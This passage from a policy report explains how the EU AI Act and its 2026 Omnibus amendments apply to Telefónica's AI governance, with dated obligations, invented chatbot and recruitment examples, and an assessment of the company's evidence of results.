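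## What did the EU AI Act change, and what evidence is there that the model works?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, made some of Telefónica's voluntary promises compulsory in Europe. Its duties depend on the use, so a company has to know what it uses AI for before it can tell what the law requires. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed some of the dates and duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates that matter most to Telefónica are now:

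| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most prohibited uses; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and other transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

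The rules on recruitment and similar uses were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets these standards, but for now Telefónica has to design its checks without most of them.

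### What the Act asks of a telecoms group

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. One of them, emotion recognition in workplaces, matters to any company with call centres. If Telefónica bought software that estimates a speaker's emotions from their voice, using it to monitor its own agents would generally be illegal. Using it on the customers those agents speak to would be a high-risk use, which the Act allows under certain conditions.

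The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and safety components in critical infrastructure. A model used to decide who may buy a handset in instalments would probably count as credit scoring, because paying in instalments is a form of borrowing.

Network systems are harder to classify. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that switches antennas off at night to save energy looks like optimisation, but Telefónica would have a much weaker case for treating it as exempt if a fault could stop people from calling an ambulance.

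The duties also depend on the company's role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, while the deployer of an emotion recognition system must tell people when they are exposed to it. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and a group that builds, buys and sells AI often will be.

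The Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty for both providers and deployers. They originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any individual's level. Telefónica's courses fit the new wording, even if the company never publishes how many people complete them.

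The Omnibus also addresses an obstacle to fairness testing, the lack of data on traits such as ethnic origin. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. The EU has now extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, with no effective alternative such as synthetic or anonymised data, and the company must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The extension doesn't oblige anyone to run the tests. Telefónica would still have to obtain the data, and many customers may not want to disclose their ethnic origin to it.

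### The present process

Telefónica describes four steps for an AI use case, meaning one particular application of AI:

1. **Identify it.** The company records the use case in a register. An internal procedure covers registration and risk analysis, and a guide explains how to document the entry.
2. **Assess the risks** to health, safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment.
3. **Set measures** to reduce those risks.
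4. **Verify** that the system meets the requirements before the company deploys it or offers it for sale.

The risk assessment improves on the first procedure for doubtful cases, which sent cases to the directors only if they threatened the company's reputation. It now considers harm to people even if the harm is unlikely to become public. But Telefónica doesn't say how serious a remaining risk must be for the company to cancel a release.

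In its annual report for 2025, Telefónica mentions two further internal procedures, one for managing "regulatory adaptation in AI" and one that defines responsibilities along the value chain. It doesn't describe their contents, but the Omnibus shows why a company would need both. In June 2026, the high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment tools that August. By the end of July, the date had moved to December 2027, so companies had to update their plans for every affected use case.

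Responsibilities along the value chain can change even if the software stays the same. If a Telefónica business area bought a general-purpose chatbot and set it up to rank job applicants, the chatbot would become a high-risk system, and Telefónica would become its provider and take on the heavier duties. The original supplier would have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give Telefónica access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Telefónica therefore needs someone to read the supplier's terms before a team repurposes the product.

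### Two illustrations

The following cases are invented and do not describe reported Telefónica products.

Telefónica builds a customer chatbot on another company's language model and releases it under its own brand, so it is both provider and deployer. The register entry lists the AI Business Owner, the model's supplier and the customer data the chatbot can access. The risk assessment shows that the chatbot could misstate a bill, reveal one customer's details to another, or leave someone unable to reach a human agent. The team limits the chatbot to the logged-in customer's account and adds a way to reach a human agent. Before release, testers try to extract other customers' data and check that every conversation opens with a notice that the customer is talking to AI.

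This chatbot is not high-risk, so Telefónica's main duties for it under the Act concern transparency. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Article 50, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires Telefónica to tell customers that they are dealing with AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In its own principles, Telefónica promises to make people aware that they are dealing with AI, without this exception.

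Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, includes chatbot responses in the content that companies need to check. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The duty to tell customers about the chatbot had no extension, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

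Telefónica buys a tool that ranks job applicants and uses it under the supplier's name, so Telefónica is only a deployer. The main risk is to fundamental rights. For instance, if the supplier trained the tool on the past hires of a company that mostly hired men, it may rank women lower for technical jobs. Before using the tool, Telefónica compares how it ranks men and women with similar qualifications. It also requires a recruiter to review the applications that the tool ranks lowest.

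Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the legal duties go much further than a notice. From December 2027, under the article reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- give responsibility for oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
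- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them;
- suspend the system and alert the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk of the kind the Act defines.

The requirement for authority matters because a recruiter who notices a bad ranking but has to follow it can't protect the applicant. If Telefónica used the tool to choose employees for promotion, it would also have to inform them and their representatives beforehand. If it had developed the tool itself, it would be the provider, with the duties listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. These include a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, a CE mark and registration in an EU database.

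The high-risk rules exempt systems already in service before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly from that date. If Telefónica installed the ranking tool before then and left it unchanged, it would owe applicants none of the duties listed above. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, but any further protection would depend on Telefónica's own rules. Systems intended for public authorities, including any that the group sells to governments, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

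### The revised principles

Telefónica revised its AI Principles on 26 June 2024, five weeks before the Act entered into force. *Telefonica Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2024) sets out six principles, which cover human-centred AI, transparency and explainability, fairness and inclusion, privacy and security, the environment, and accountability along the value chain.

The environmental principle is new. Telefónica says it will "strive to assess" the impact of its AI systems and take measures to reduce their carbon footprint.

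The accountability principle replaces the one on partners and third parties. It covers Telefónica's own developments, components from other companies and the products it sells. The company says it works to make decisions traceable throughout the process, and that its governance model provides "proof and evidence" for audits. This could make answers in the self-assessment questionnaire easier to check.

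The 2018 principles left out robustness. It now appears under privacy and security, where Telefónica promises that its systems will be robust against attacks and attempts at manipulation. This would cover someone tricking a chatbot into revealing data, but not a chatbot misreading an ordinary bill. Telefónica partly fills this gap under the accountability principle, where it promises to "strive to ensure the correct functioning" of AI systems throughout their life.

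Some of the promises have become weaker. In 2018 Telefónica promised to understand the logic behind decisions that significantly affect people's lives. The 2024 text covers the conclusions of AI models more generally, but says only, "We try to comprehend the logic", and commits the company to balancing explainability against performance. This promise may be more realistic for a company that buys complex models, but it is also much harder to break. The new text also omits the contractual right to verify what suppliers declare about their logic and data. From December 2027 the Act will partly make up for this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

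### What the law required and what Telefónica chose

The Act does not require companies to publish AI principles, and it was only one of Telefónica's reasons for revising its principles. Telefónica also cites generative AI and its own experience, and says it wanted "above all" to include its commitment to the environment.

Much of the governance model is also voluntary. The Act doesn't require RAI Champions or a risk assessment of every low-risk use case. It doesn't explicitly require a register of all AI use cases either, though a large company would struggle to find its high-risk uses without one.

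Telefónica also chose to apply the model across the whole group, including Brazil. A ranking tool built and used only in Brazil should go through the same process as one in Spain, although the Act would generally not cover the Brazilian tool.

Telefónica made the model binding through an internal regulation dated 1 December 2023, eight months before the Act entered into force. The company probably had the coming law in mind, since the Commission had proposed it in 2021. Crespo de la Mata writes in *Telefónica is revolutionising compliance with artificial intelligence* that the Compliance department drove the model forward under its regulatory remit.

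### The evidence of results

Telefónica assesses its own model favourably. Its annual report for 2025 describes a "solid implementation" of the AI Governance Model across the group, and Crespo de la Mata, who speaks for Compliance at Telefónica, calls international AI compliance "a reality". The report lists procedures, guides, courses and roles to support its claim. This is reasonable evidence that Telefónica has built a process, but much weaker evidence that the process catches biased or unsafe systems.

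The same report acknowledges that the company has defined no quantitative indicators of progress in Responsibility by Design, the wider product review. Telefónica had aimed to put all its products and services through the review by 2025. The report for 2025 says only that the analysis of products and services "has continued", so readers can't tell whether the company reached its goal.

Telefónica already measures similar work on privacy. It counts the records of data processing that its companies create and the employees who work exclusively on privacy, and its Internal Audit department checks compliance under an annual plan. It could similarly count registered AI use cases and the staff who review them. According to the report, Telefónica monitors AI systems, but the report's description of the AI Governance Model doesn't mention a comparable audit.

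The report also states that, apart from the digital divide, the potential harms it discusses under access to products and services "have not materialised". These appear to include discrimination by AI systems. The reliability of this statement depends on the company's ability to detect such harm, since the customers affected can't see the pattern. Outsiders can't tell a good record from a lack of testing without knowing how many models Telefónica tested for bias and what it found.

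Muñoz Marcos, one of Telefónica's own experts, argues in *AI regulation* that governance is impossible without an inventory of AI systems, and that this "need not be based on self-declaration" but on automated monitoring. He doesn't say whether Telefónica already works this way. A company could, for example, search its software licences, cloud accounts and network traffic for AI services and compare the results with its register. If the search found 250 systems and the register listed only 200, at least 50 undeclared systems would not have gone through the risk assessment. The company couldn't discover this from a register based on declarations alone.

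Automated monitoring has limits too. It can detect that a department uses a language model, but often not whether the department uses it to summarise meetings or to rank job applicants, which carry different legal duties. It may also miss AI features inside ordinary office software. People would still have to explain what each system is for, but the company would no longer rely only on them to learn which systems are in use.

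Muñoz Marcos also wants indicators that link responsible practices to results such as fewer incidents, less fraud, fewer complaints and greater acceptance of AI features. Some of these are better measures of commercial success than of responsibility. A model that refuses honest customers might still reduce fraud without attracting many complaints. Error rates for different groups would be more informative.

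Regulators can't yet judge whether Telefónica complies with the Act's most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, because they don't apply until December 2027. Outside rankings based on companies' published policies can compare Telefónica's promises with its competitors', but they don't show how its AI models behave.

An independent test of a particular product would be stronger evidence. For a recruitment tool, a researcher could submit pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name and compare the responses. The researcher would need Telefónica's cooperation to tell whether the tool or a recruiter had caused any difference.
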